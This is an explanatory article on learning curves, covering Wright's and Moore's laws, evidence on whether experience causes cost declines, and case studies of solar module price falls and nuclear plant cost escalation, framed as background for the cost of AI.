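# Why some technologies get cheaper with scale and others do not, and what this implies for the cost of AI

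## What is a learning curve, and what can it show?

A learning curve relates the cost of one unit of a product to the total number of units its makers have produced so far. Engineers first drew such curves for aircraft, and economists and planners have since drawn them for ships, chemicals, memory chips, solar panels and power stations. Some of these products became cheaper by orders of magnitude as output grew. Others barely changed in cost, and a few, including nuclear plants in some countries, became more expensive. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because AI depends on both kinds of product: chips, which factories make by the million, and data centres, which are large construction projects. Governments subsidise young technologies, and forecasters extrapolate their costs, largely on the basis of this relation.

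### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had begun comparing cost with quantity in 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), an Air Force thesis that reviews the early literature. Wright found that each time the number of aeroplanes built doubled, the average labour cost per plane fell by a constant percentage, about 20%. Material and overhead costs fell too. His claim covered only a given model from a given plant, with no major design changes during the run.

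In its usual modern form, Wright's law is

C(x) = C1 · x^(-b)

Here x is cumulative output, the number of units made since the first one; C(x) is the cost of unit number x; C1 is the cost of the first unit; and b is an exponent, fitted to the data, that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(-b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate is the resulting percentage cut, 1 - 2^(-b). (Some authors quote the part that remains, 2^(-b), and call it the progress ratio, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%.)

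If the learning rate is 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, and the eighth $51. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 costs 0.8^10 of the first, or about $11. Another ten doublings would reduce the cost to a little over $1, but would require about a million more units. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, these costs form a straight line.

Wright's C was the average cost of all planes built so far. J. R. Crawford, using Second World War data, applied the same formula to the cost of each individual unit, and defence cost analysts adopted both methods (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025). The choice of method changes the level of the curve more than its slope. If the running average follows the power law, the newest unit soon costs about (1 - b) times that average, and both then fall at about the same rate. At a 20% learning rate, the newest unit costs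 about 32% less than the average.

People have doubted the straight line almost since it was proposed. Wright himself reported that his total-cost curve changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th plane. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, took up the question for the research institute RAND, and Colasuonno retells one of his algebraic arguments. If total cost and each of its components are straight lines on logarithmic axes, all the components must have the same slope. In practice, their slopes differ. Colasuonno cites departmental data from W. Z. Hirsch in which assembly work had a learning rate of about 25% and machining about 13%. Suppose a product's cost starts out half assembly and half machining. The first doubling cuts cost by 19%. After ten doublings, machining makes up four fifths of the remaining cost, so the next doubling cuts it by only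 15%.

### What the axes measure

Companies guard their cost figures, so many learning curves plot prices instead. The well-known solar panel curve in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, for example, shows the price falling from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. Prices include a margin, which can change independently of costs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a model of the aircraft industry, by the economist Benkard, that addresses why makers sell planes below cost. Even a monopolist might do this, since each early sale makes later planes cheaper to build, so the practice is not necessarily an attempt to ruin rivals. Margins can also widen as costs fall. Bruce Henderson, founder of the Boston Consulting Group, looked at semiconductor prices in the 1960s and found that some fell steadily with experience while others stayed flat for years and then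 dropped steeply. During the flat years, sellers may simply have been keeping the savings.

The horizontal axis of a learning curve shows cumulative output, which is easy to confuse with annual output. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes economies of scale, which depend on how much a maker produces now, from experience, which depends on how much it has ever produced. The two usually rise together, but *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a case from the Second World War in which production fell while experience kept growing. Ford began building the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month that September, and had cut output drastically by the following spring. Labour hours per car still kept falling, along a nearly straight line against cumulative output. Scale alone does not easily explain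 this, but one vehicle is limited evidence, and an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving once production slowed.

A learning curve can track the cost of equipment, such as a kilowatt of power station capacity, or the cost of the service people want from it, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and the two curves can have quite different slopes. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of a kilowatt-hour from American coal plants between 1882 and 2006 as the sum of operation and maintenance, fuel, and capital. The capital part is the yearly loan repayment on the plant divided by the electricity it generates in a year, so a plant that runs half as many hours as another that cost the same to build has twice the capital cost per kilowatt-hour.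 The fuel part depends on efficiency. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was above 30%, which made power much cheaper without lowering the price of coal.

### Causes that one curve mixes together

The name "learning curve" suggests that costs fall because workers get better with practice. Colasuonno preferred "progress curve" because nobody could say how much of the saving came from workers' learning and how much from management, engineering changes and simpler methods. For example, the labour hours needed to build each Liberty ship fell as American yards produced these cargo vessels in large numbers during the Second World War. A 1965 analysis credited the fall to individual and organisational learning, but when Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards' equipment in 2001, he found that most of the gain came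 from additional capital.

A learning curve also reflects the effects of research. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of a large chemicals producer in which cost followed experience most closely for products that had their own process research projects. This could still be called an effect of experience, because a firm has more reason to improve a process it uses a lot, but repetition alone would not have produced the saving. Input prices affect the curve too, so a manufacturer whose steel gets cheaper will appear to have learned. If the curve plots prices rather than costs, an industry will also appear to have learned when new competitors squeeze its profit margins.

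Larger units can lower costs separately from larger factories. In energy, this effect is especially hard to separate from learning because analysts measure both plant size and cumulative output in megawatts. Healey (2015), in *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, tried to remove the effect of unit size for coal boilers, wind turbines, solar modules, reactors and other energy equipment. Using an estimate from earlier studies of how much cost per kilowatt falls when a unit gets bigger, he removed that saving year by year and refitted the curves. The median learning rate per doubling of capacity fell from 6.5% to 2.4%.

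That result depends heavily on the size effects assumed. The estimates Healey considers best lower the median from about 6% to 4%, but the strongest published ones lower it to about 1% and the weakest raise it to nearly 9%. The fall he reports for solar modules, from 22.6% to 12.3%, looks too large even on his own inputs. The average module grew about fourfold between 1976 and 2001, which his size coefficient implies would lower the cost per watt by about 17%, but the actual drop was 94%. The discrepancy seems to arise because he subtracts the savings in dollars, so a saving from the 1970s, when a watt cost $60, still affects the figure for a year when it cost $4. His general argument holds up better than his numbers, since part of the apparent learning did come from size in technologies whose units grew a lot, such as coal boilers.

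### Why Wright's law and Moore's law fit equally well

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Applied to costs, Moore's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The formula depends on time rather than on production, as Wright's law does. Data mostly cannot settle which of the two laws is right.

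Suppose output has grown by 30% a year for a long time. Cumulative output is then always about 4.3 times the latest year's output, so it also grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years. At a 20% learning rate, each year multiplies cost by 1.3^(-0.32), or 0.92. Cost therefore falls by about 8% a year, which is the constant yearly decline that Moore's law describes. In general, if output grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law with exponent b and Moore's law with a yearly rate of b · g describe the same path. Devendra Sahal made this point in the 1970s.

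Fluctuations in real output are little help in telling the two laws apart, because adding up past production smooths them out. In the wartime figures for the US Army Air Forces, monthly growth in output varied by about 4.7 percentage points around its average, while growth in cumulative output varied by only about 0.6. Goff, a mathematician who writes on energy subsidies, points out that the two laws give very similar forecasts for solar panels when researchers test them on past prices.

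Wright's law and Moore's law predict different costs when an industry's growth rate changes. If annual output in the example levelled off, then ten years later cost would be falling by about 2% a year under Wright's law but still by 8% a year under Moore's. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a product, because its purchases would bring the price down under Wright's law, whereas under Moore's law it could get the same price by waiting, without spending anything.

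### Does experience cause the fall?

Falling costs can cause output to grow, rather than the other way round, because cheaper goods sell more. If cost falls for an outside reason, such as a better material from another industry, sales rise, and a chart of cost against cumulative output will show a learning curve even though the growth in output did not cause the fall in cost. *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) makes this objection to the climate and energy models that had adopted learning curves.

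His argument fits in a few symbols. Let cost fall for two reasons: experience, with true exponent b, and outside progress at a rate a per year. Let buyers purchase ε% more for each 1% drop in price, and let demand also grow by itself at a rate d. An analyst who fits an ordinary learning curve to the result will not recover b. The fitted exponent is

(a + b · d) / (a · ε + d)

The fitted exponent equals b if there is no outside progress (a = 0), but otherwise it generally does not. If there is outside progress but b and d are zero, experience has no effect on cost and demand responds only to price. The fitted exponent is then 1/ε, which is the size of the exponent in the demand curve when price is written as a function of quantity. With ε = 3, the analyst reports a learning rate of 21%, almost exactly Wright's figure, even though experience has not lowered the cost.

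When production grows exponentially, adding a time trend to the regression cannot reliably show how much of the fall in cost comes from experience. Experience and time are then nearly the same variable, for the reason Sahal gave, so the estimates become unstable.

We need a case where output rose sharply for reasons unrelated to cost and then fell again. Lafond and colleagues used American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs set demand. The criteria for placing contracts included price in 1940, but by March 1942 a new list of three criteria put speed of delivery first and left out price. Because orders surged, levelled off and then shrank, experience did not simply rise steadily with time. The researchers assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified munitions handbook, and jointly estimated the effects of experience and a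 common time trend. The learning rates below are derived from their coefficients.

| Data | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit: 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, early and late in the war: 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices: indices for branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

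So experience and outside progress each account for about half of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), gives the same rough split. Current monthly output added almost nothing once experience and outside progress were in the equation. Our World in Data cites the study as showing that experience drove the fall in prices, but omits the role of outside progress.

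The three rows are not equally reliable. The labour-hours result holds up under most of the checks that Lafond and colleagues ran, but new machinery lowers hours by more than it lowers cost. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears when each branch can have its own time trend, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a real effect. The researchers also had to guess how much of each product firms had made before the war. The share due to the time trend stays below about 70% under every guess they found plausible. "Experience" includes everything that grows with a product's cumulative output, including research, so a government cannot use the study to decide whether to buy more units or fund more engineers. The factories also mostly built fixed designs, whereas solar panels and chips change from one generation to the next.

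Even so, this is much better evidence than another straight line on a logarithmic plot. If the wartime ratios applied to a modern product, which is far from certain, a fitted learning rate of 20% would fall to between 12% and 17% when only the effect of experience was counted.

### How much learning rates differ

Way and colleagues cite a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. After ten doublings, a product with a 5% learning rate still costs 60% of what it did at first, while one with a 40% rate costs less than 1%. The survey covers products that someone thought worth studying, which probably tilts it towards those that got cheaper. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law at all, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

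Among the energy technologies in Healey's sample, before any correction for size, solar modules had a learning rate of 23%, hydroelectric plants 7% and plants that liquefy natural gas 4%. Estimates for the same technology can differ considerably, and a review that Goff cites gives 1.4% for hydroelectricity. He also mentions a study that gives 3% to 4% for American shale oil.

Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have improvement rates near zero. The inflation-adjusted price of American coal fluctuated without a long-term trend between 1882 and 2006, even as mining experience accumulated. McNerney and colleagues suggest that this is because coal is a traded commodity. If its price had a predictable direction, traders could easily profit from it until the pattern vanished. They conclude that the price of coal sets a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity, however cheap the plants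 become.

A product's cost can also stay flat because its cumulative output rarely doubles. In the wartime contract data, the only branch whose prices rose was the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods that American firms had been making in quantity long before the war. If a mature product's cumulative output grows by 2% a year, even a 20% learning rate lowers its cost by only 0.6% a year, and a small rise in wages or material prices will hide that decline.

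Some learning rates are negative, meaning that cost rose as output accumulated. Healey's figure for American nuclear plants is -76% per doubling. Goff regards negative rates as a sign that the model has failed, because he sees no plausible way that building more of something would by itself make it more expensive. He suspects other causes. Coal plants partly support his view. Their construction cost per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970, then rose for two decades, and McNerney and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise to pollution controls. The later plants cost more partly because they were cleaner, which a curve of dollars per kilowatt doesn't show.

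## Why did solar panels become so cheap?

A solar panel, or module, is a set of solar cells wired together behind glass. Nearly all modules use cells made of crystalline silicon, which is also used in computer chips. Manufacturers price modules per watt of output in full sunlight. The price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to about $0.09 by the end of 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap. Cumulative output doubled about 23 times as the price fell more than a thousandfold, and the roadmap puts the learning rate, the percentage fall in price with each doubling, at 26%.

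Other estimates of the learning rate start at about 20%. Our World in Data uses 20.2%, an average that de La Tour and colleagues calculated in 2013 from earlier studies. The roadmap's figure was 21% for the years up to 2015, as pv magazine's *7th ITRPV* reported, and it has risen since because recent prices have dropped below the old line. Starting the fit later changes the result far more. TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Industry Sets 703 GW Shipment Record in 2024* gives a rate of 40.7% for 2006 to 2024. But silicon was scarce and expensive in 2006, and there was a glut of modules in 2024, so a line between those years is probably too steep to extrapolate. After ten more doublings, even a 26% rate would give a price less than half that at 20%.

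The next doubling of cumulative output will also take longer unless sales pick up. Manufacturers shipped 706 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of modules in 2025, barely more than the year before. At that pace, the next doubling would take four and a half years, whereas the last took a little over two.

### Breaking down the cost of a module

A learning curve does not show what made modules cheaper. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from the way factories make them. A factory slices a silicon ingot into thin wafers, turns each wafer into a cell, and assembles the cells into a module. The researchers wrote the cost per watt, in slightly different notation, as

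C = α / (σ · A · η · y) × [A · v · ρ · p + A · c + q · (K/K0)^(-s)]

The square brackets contain the module cost per wafer, which has three parts: silicon, other materials such as glass and silver paste, and plant costs (labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation). The fraction in front converts this into a cost per watt. The table below lists the variables, and the other symbols are constants. σ is the strength of full sunlight, α the share of the module's area that cells cover, ρ the density of silicon, and K0 a reference plant size. The exponent s, which the researchers set at 0.27, measures economies of scale, so a plant ten times larger has plant costs per wafer about 46% lower.

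Efficiency (η) and yield (y) sit outside the square brackets, so improving either lowers all three parts of the cost. A module that turns 25% more of the sunlight into electricity costs 20% less per watt, other things being equal. Larger wafers help less because they need proportionally more silicon and glass, so wafer area (A) cancels out of both materials terms and only plant costs fall.

The harder step is to divide the fall in cost among variables that all changed at once. Better efficiency saves much more money when silicon costs $126 a kilogram than when it costs $26, so the saving credited to efficiency seems to depend on which change is counted first. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this problem by using logarithms. Each of the three cost parts is a product of its variables, so the change in its logarithm is the sum of one term per variable. To convert a term back into dollars, they multiply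 it by an average value of that cost part over the period, (C2 - C1) / (ln C2 - ln C1), where C1 and C2 are its values at the start and end.

Higher efficiency accounts for about $6 of the $25 per watt fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2001, or 24%. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, a change of 0.49 in its natural logarithm. The silicon part of the cost fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt, with a logarithmic mean of $3.48. The corresponding means for other materials and plant costs are $3.91 and $4.94, so the three add up to $12.33. Multiplying $12.33 by 0.49 gives about $6.

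| Variable | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share of cost fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency (η) | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Other materials, cost per area (c), 1980 = 100 | 100 | 24 | 15 | 22% | 14% |
| Silicon price per kilogram (p) | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used per area of wafer (v), in cm of thickness | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.04 | 15% | 8% |
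| Wafer area (A), in cm² | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% |
| Plant size (K), in megawatts a year | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Yield, the share of output without faults (y) | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Plant costs at a fixed plant size (q), 1980 = 100 | 100 | 127 | 114 | -5% | 4% |
| **Module cost per watt (2015 dollars)** | **$29.07** | **$4.08** | **$1.08** | | |

(The two indexed rows are derived from the study's other figures.)

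Before 2001, the savings came from many sources. For instance, wafers became thinner and less of each ingot was wasted. After 2001, plant size mattered most, as a typical factory grew 75-fold.

Efficiency accounts for 23% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012 and plant size for 11%, according to the study. These shares mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall happened. The proportional falls were closer, at sevenfold before 2001 and nearly fourfold after. Weighting the two periods by their proportional falls would raise the share of plant size to nearly 20%.

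### How much came from practice?

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted the variables by the kind of activity that changed them. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. Efficiency, wafer area and silicon use went under research, plant size under economies of scale, and yield under learning by doing. They split the saving on other materials equally between research and scale. Cheaper silicon counted as a benefit from the chip industry before 2001 and as an economy of scale afterwards.

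When added up this way, the table's figures put research at about 61% of the fall before 2001 and 43% after. The share from economies of scale rises from 19% to 47%, while the share from learning by doing stays at 7%.

The 7% figure depends only on a judgement about yield. Workers and engineers on the factory floor probably also helped reduce silicon waste and make larger wafers workable, as the researchers acknowledge. If all of those savings came from practice, it would account for about a third of the fall in cost over the whole period. That extreme seems unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7%.

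Gregory Nemet, who studies energy policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pioneered this approach in a 2006 study. He also found that learning by doing had only a limited effect on module costs between the 1970s and the early 2000s. But he attributed 46% of the fall in costs between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues later attributed only 8% to it over a similar period. Most of this gap seems to come from differences between the models. Nemet let all costs fall with plant size, including materials, and he measured plant size in watts, so a more efficient module also made the factory count as larger. Kavlak and colleagues avoided that double counting by measuring plant size in modules. Still, a nearly sixfold disagreement is a reason to treat any single share with caution.

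Although practice played a small role, sales still helped lower costs, because companies do more research and build bigger factories when they expect to sell more. A learning curve counts all of this as experience. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar power, produced about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They credit those policies with all the savings from scale and practice, plus half of those from research, assuming that companies paid for about half of the research. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would still be roughly a third. The 60% estimate seems too high, since some customers would have bought modules without subsidies. The study also estimates that at most 23% of the fall came from progress outside the solar industry, mostly by chip makers. Nordhaus warned that a learning curve would wrongly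 credit this kind of progress to experience.

### From American laboratories to Chinese factories

Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* summarises Nemet's history of how several countries contributed to the decline. The United States led research in the 1950s, and American and Japanese government programmes supported the technology in the 1970s. In the 2000s Germany subsidised solar power on a large scale, mainly through feed-in tariffs, which guarantee the owner of a solar installation a fixed price for its electricity. In the 2010s Chinese companies built on this work and manufactured modules in much larger volumes. This timing fits the decomposition, in which factory size became the main source of savings only after 2001.

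China now has more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). The report attributes China's low equipment costs to economies of scale, fierce domestic competition and companies that own several stages of production. Another IRENA model, described in PV Tech's *IRENA: Vietnam is cheapest country for domestic solar production*, estimates that a module made entirely within one country costs $0.284 per watt in Germany and $0.18 in Vietnam, about the same as in China. Electricity prices and labour explain most of the differences. Making the module in Germany therefore costs about 60% more, a small gap compared with the thousandfold fall since 1976.

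### When the price departs from the cost

Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers mostly used silicon that chip makers had rejected as too impure. Around 2006, their demand for polysilicon, the purified raw material, overtook that of the chip industry. Supply could not keep up, and polysilicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008. Module prices stopped falling and for a time rose, even though factories were getting better at making modules. Module makers paid the higher polysilicon price, but much of it was extra profit for polysilicon producers. Those producers expanded, and the price came down again. The Kavlak decomposition does not show this rise and fall because it compares 2001 with 2012.

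Polysilicon prices followed a similar pattern more recently, rising from about $11 a kilogram in 2020 to $39 in 2022, then falling below $5 in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues.

Since 2023 the industry has instead had too much capacity. The roadmap estimates that factories could make about 1,460 GW of modules a year at the end of 2025, twice what they shipped. Jäger-Waldau (2026), in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, puts capacity even higher, at 1,635 GW, though he notes that many of the older production lines are probably no longer competitive. Module prices fell by half in 2023 alone (pv magazine, *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023*, 2024). Chinese companies often sold at or below manufacturing cost, and IEA PVPS's *Trends 2025* (2025) describes prices low enough to threaten manufacturers in every region. The end-2025 price of $0.09 is half the $0.18 that IRENA's model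 gives as the cost of a Chinese module, although the model may include costs that companies with idle factories no longer try to recover.

The glut distorts the long-run learning rate only slightly. If the latest price were $0.18 instead of $0.09, the rate between 1976 and 2025 would be about two percentage points lower, because the curve covers so many doublings. The glut matters much more for forecasts of the next few years, where a forecaster could easily mistake manufacturers' losses for progress. Some of the recent fall in price may also reflect worse products. Dardour and colleagues cite factory inspections which found that cost-cutting and rapid expansion had reduced quality.

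Module prices had already risen by about a cent per watt by the end of 2025. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes this to Chinese market reforms that froze new factory capacity. The cost of raw materials now limits how much further prices can fall, much as the price of coal did for coal-fired electricity. Silver alone cost about 2.5 cents per watt in June 2026, more than a quarter of the module price at the end of 2025, so manufacturers are trying to replace it with copper.

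### Why installed systems fell more slowly

A solar farm also needs inverters (which convert the modules' direct current for the grid), frames, cables, land, permits and people to build it. The average cost of a solar farm worldwide fell from $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010 to $667 in 2025, according to Dardour and colleagues. At $0.09 per watt, the modules account for only $90 of the $667, so the average solar farm would still cost about 87% as much if they were free.

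Soft costs made up about 36% of total installed cost in the countries that IRENA surveyed. Half of this was installation work, and the rest was design, permits, financing and the developer's margin. Modules and inverters together made up 35%, and they accounted for 60% of the fall in installed cost between 2010 and 2024, as pv magazine reports. These figures imply that the cost of modules and inverters fell by roughly 92%, and all other costs, including frames and cables, by about 80%. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different samples, but the other costs clearly fell a lot too.

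Soft costs fell more slowly partly because they depend on local conditions. Klemun's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Effects of hardware and soft features on the performance evolution*, points to factors such as wages and the time each task takes, which vary from place to place. A factory in China can ship an improved module everywhere, but that doesn't shorten a permit procedure in Ohio. More efficient modules do help indirectly, because fewer have to be installed per kilowatt. Machines can also take over some of the work. At the Culcairn solar farm in Australia, robots that mounted 10,000 modules cut installation costs by 30%.

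In 2025 a large solar farm cost $533 per kilowatt in China, $850 in Germany, $1,180 in the United States and an average of $921 in Oceania, which includes Australia. American costs rose by 9% that year, which Dardour and colleagues attribute to import tariffs and supply problems. American-assembled modules sold for about $0.30 per watt in July 2026, 21 cents above the world price, and a difference that large would explain roughly a third of the gap between American and Chinese solar farm costs. Nemet also blames slow permits and inspections for the high American costs. German costs rose by 40% in one year even though modules got cheaper, because other equipment and services became more expensive. A change that large may partly reflect which projects happened to finish in 2025.

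Regional learning rates for installed systems can mislead. IRENA estimates rates of 22% for China, 29% for the United States and 49% for Europe, each measured against the region's own installed capacity. European builders are unlikely to have learned twice as fast as Chinese ones. Europe already had a lot of solar capacity in 2010, so its total has doubled only a few times since, while global production has made the modules it imports cheaper.

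A cheaper solar farm does not always produce cheaper electricity. The average installed cost fell by 6% in 2025, but solar electricity from new projects still cost about $44 per megawatt-hour, mainly because market reforms in China made projects there more expensive to finance.

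## Why did nuclear plants become dearer in some countries and not in others?

Much of a nuclear plant's cost depends on local conditions, as a solar farm's soft costs do, because builders assemble the plant mostly on site over five years or more. Researchers usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would have cost if builders had finished it at once and paid no interest. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that the overnight cost per kilowatt rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China it had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since.

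Overnight cost leaves out interest, which made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. With those shares, the total cost of a plant would have risen by 86% even if its overnight cost had not changed.

### Where the money went in America

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of -115% from 107 American plants. The cost per kilowatt rose 2.15-fold with each doubling of national capacity, so after three doublings it was about ten times as high. Healey's estimate was -76%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Experience did not necessarily cause the rise, because wages, safety rules and reactor sizes all grew over the same years.

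American utilities ordered many different designs, so costs could have fallen for each design while the average rose. Under one international guideline, planners should expect costs to fall 6% per doubling once builders have installed 8 gigawatts of a design. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within all four standard American designs that passed that mark. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. Plants of one design shared a reactor model but differed in other ways, so these results don't show what would happen if a builder repeated a whole plant exactly.

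The researchers then split the cost of a typical plant, with the same Westinghouse reactor model in 1976 and 1987, into 61 accounts from a Department of Energy database:

C = (c1 + c2 + … + c61) / Q

C is the cost per watt, each c is the cost of one component or service, and Q is the plant's electrical output. An account's share of the increase is its own change divided by the change in the sum. (The logarithms that Kavlak and colleagues needed for solar modules are unnecessary here because the accounts simply add up.)

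Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the rise. They include engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The database's 1988 edition attributes the rise to new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, rework after design changes, extreme demands for precision, and low morale. It does not give a cost for each cause.

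To get further, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled one structure in detail: the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. For each material, its cost per watt is

(V / Q) × (f · p + w / v)

The building's design did not change between 1976 and 1987, but the volume of material that workers installed per hour fell by 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. At constant wages, that raises the labour cost of a given volume by 67% for steel and 100% for concrete. Productivity also fell in American construction generally, but at a fifth to a sixth of the rate. According to interviews from the period, skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, or because other crews were in the way.

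About 80% of the containment building's cost increase came after 1987, mainly because of a new design. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, which requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it. Each layer must then stand on its own, so the steel is five times thicker. Crews building AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and at VC Summer in South Carolina installed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than estimated in industry guidelines. The owners of VC Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

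Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the containment building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety personnel and procedures that interfered with work on site. This probably understates the cost of safety, because they count the thicker steel shell under research and development, although safety was one of the reasons for the new design. The building's direct costs are only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so the share for the whole plant could be quite different.

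### How much did French costs rise?

Nuclear plants also became more expensive to build in France, even though it avoided many of America's problems. One state-owned utility, EDF, ordered 58 reactors in long series, starting from a licensed Westinghouse design, and managed their construction itself under stable regulation. In *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, Grubler (2012) estimated that the cost per kilowatt rose 2.5-fold, or nearly threefold including the last series, which he called "negative learning".

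EDF had not published costs for individual reactors, so Grubler inferred them from its yearly construction spending and building schedules. In 2012 France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published a cost for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) and found that cost rose only 1.5-fold between the first pair and the last.

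| Series (reactors) | Built | Average building time | Grubler's cost per kW (first series = 100) | Audited cost per kW (first series = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 (6) | 1971–79 | 63 months | 100 | 100 |
| CP1 (18) | 1974–85 | 65 months | 112 | 122 |
| CP2 (10) | 1976–87 | 67 months | 133 | 129 |
| P4 (8) | 1977–86 | 78 months | 141 | 146 |
| P'4 (12) | 1979–93 | 90 months | 171 | 140 |
| N4 (4) | 1984–99 | 126 months | 224–271 | 165 |

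(The indices are derived from the average cost of each series.)

The two sets of figures agree well until the last two series. The 1.5-fold figure also depends on which later pair is compared with the first. The reactors at Chooz, finished two years before the last pair, cost almost twice as much per kilowatt as the first pair.

Grubler and two co-authors later objected that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, from a total of €83 billion. The omission affects the trend only if those costs fell more heavily on the later reactors. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, obtained the engineering costs from EDF and added them back. In their data, the cost rose from €920 per kilowatt in 1980 to €2,200 in 2000. French costs therefore probably about doubled, though the size of the increase depends on which reactors one compares.

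Grubler mainly blames changes in design. EDF moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, then altered the Westinghouse design to make it more French, and finally built the N4, an entirely French design. The changes improved some safety features, but he thinks the main motives were larger output, more work for French suppliers and technological prestige.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tested whether repeated construction lowers cost, using 128 observations from France and the United States. They estimated cost and building time together, since a utility can pay more to finish sooner. Experience lowered cost only when the same firm managed construction of the same reactor model again. They put the saving on the second unit at 12.4%, although their coefficient seems to imply about 8%. Building several models at once raised costs by making projects take longer.

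In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's model, innovation made nuclear plants more expensive, and a country with 1% more nuclear patents had costs about 1.4% higher. They suggest that nuclear research has mostly aimed at safety. For solar modules, by contrast, research brought much of the cost reduction.

Building the same design repeatedly did not make costs uniform, either. In the audited figures, the cost per kilowatt differs by 46% between two pairs of CP1 reactors completed in 1981, one pair at Tricastin and the other at Gravelines.

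### The dispute over "negative learning"

Grubler describes how building more nuclear plants could by itself make them more expensive, though Goff doubts this. As operators run more reactors, they discover unexpected problems, and designers add systems to deal with them. Builders also use their experience to attempt larger and more complicated plants. Costs then rise with experience even if every worker gets better at the job.

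Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. (Ted Nordhaus, of the American research group the Breakthrough Institute, is not the economist who criticised learning curves.) They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose unusually steeply in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study points out that South Korea began by importing large, proven reactors, and that a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants. South Korea also usually built reactors in pairs, often with four to eight on a site.

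Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, made several objections:

- Overnight costs hide the interest that builds up when construction takes longer.
- Some of the early declines come from American demonstration reactors of the 1950s and 1960s, many of them only tens of megawatts in size, which say little about plants of 1,000 megawatts.
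- Since about 1970, South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell, and its figures come from its own nuclear utility, without an independent audit.

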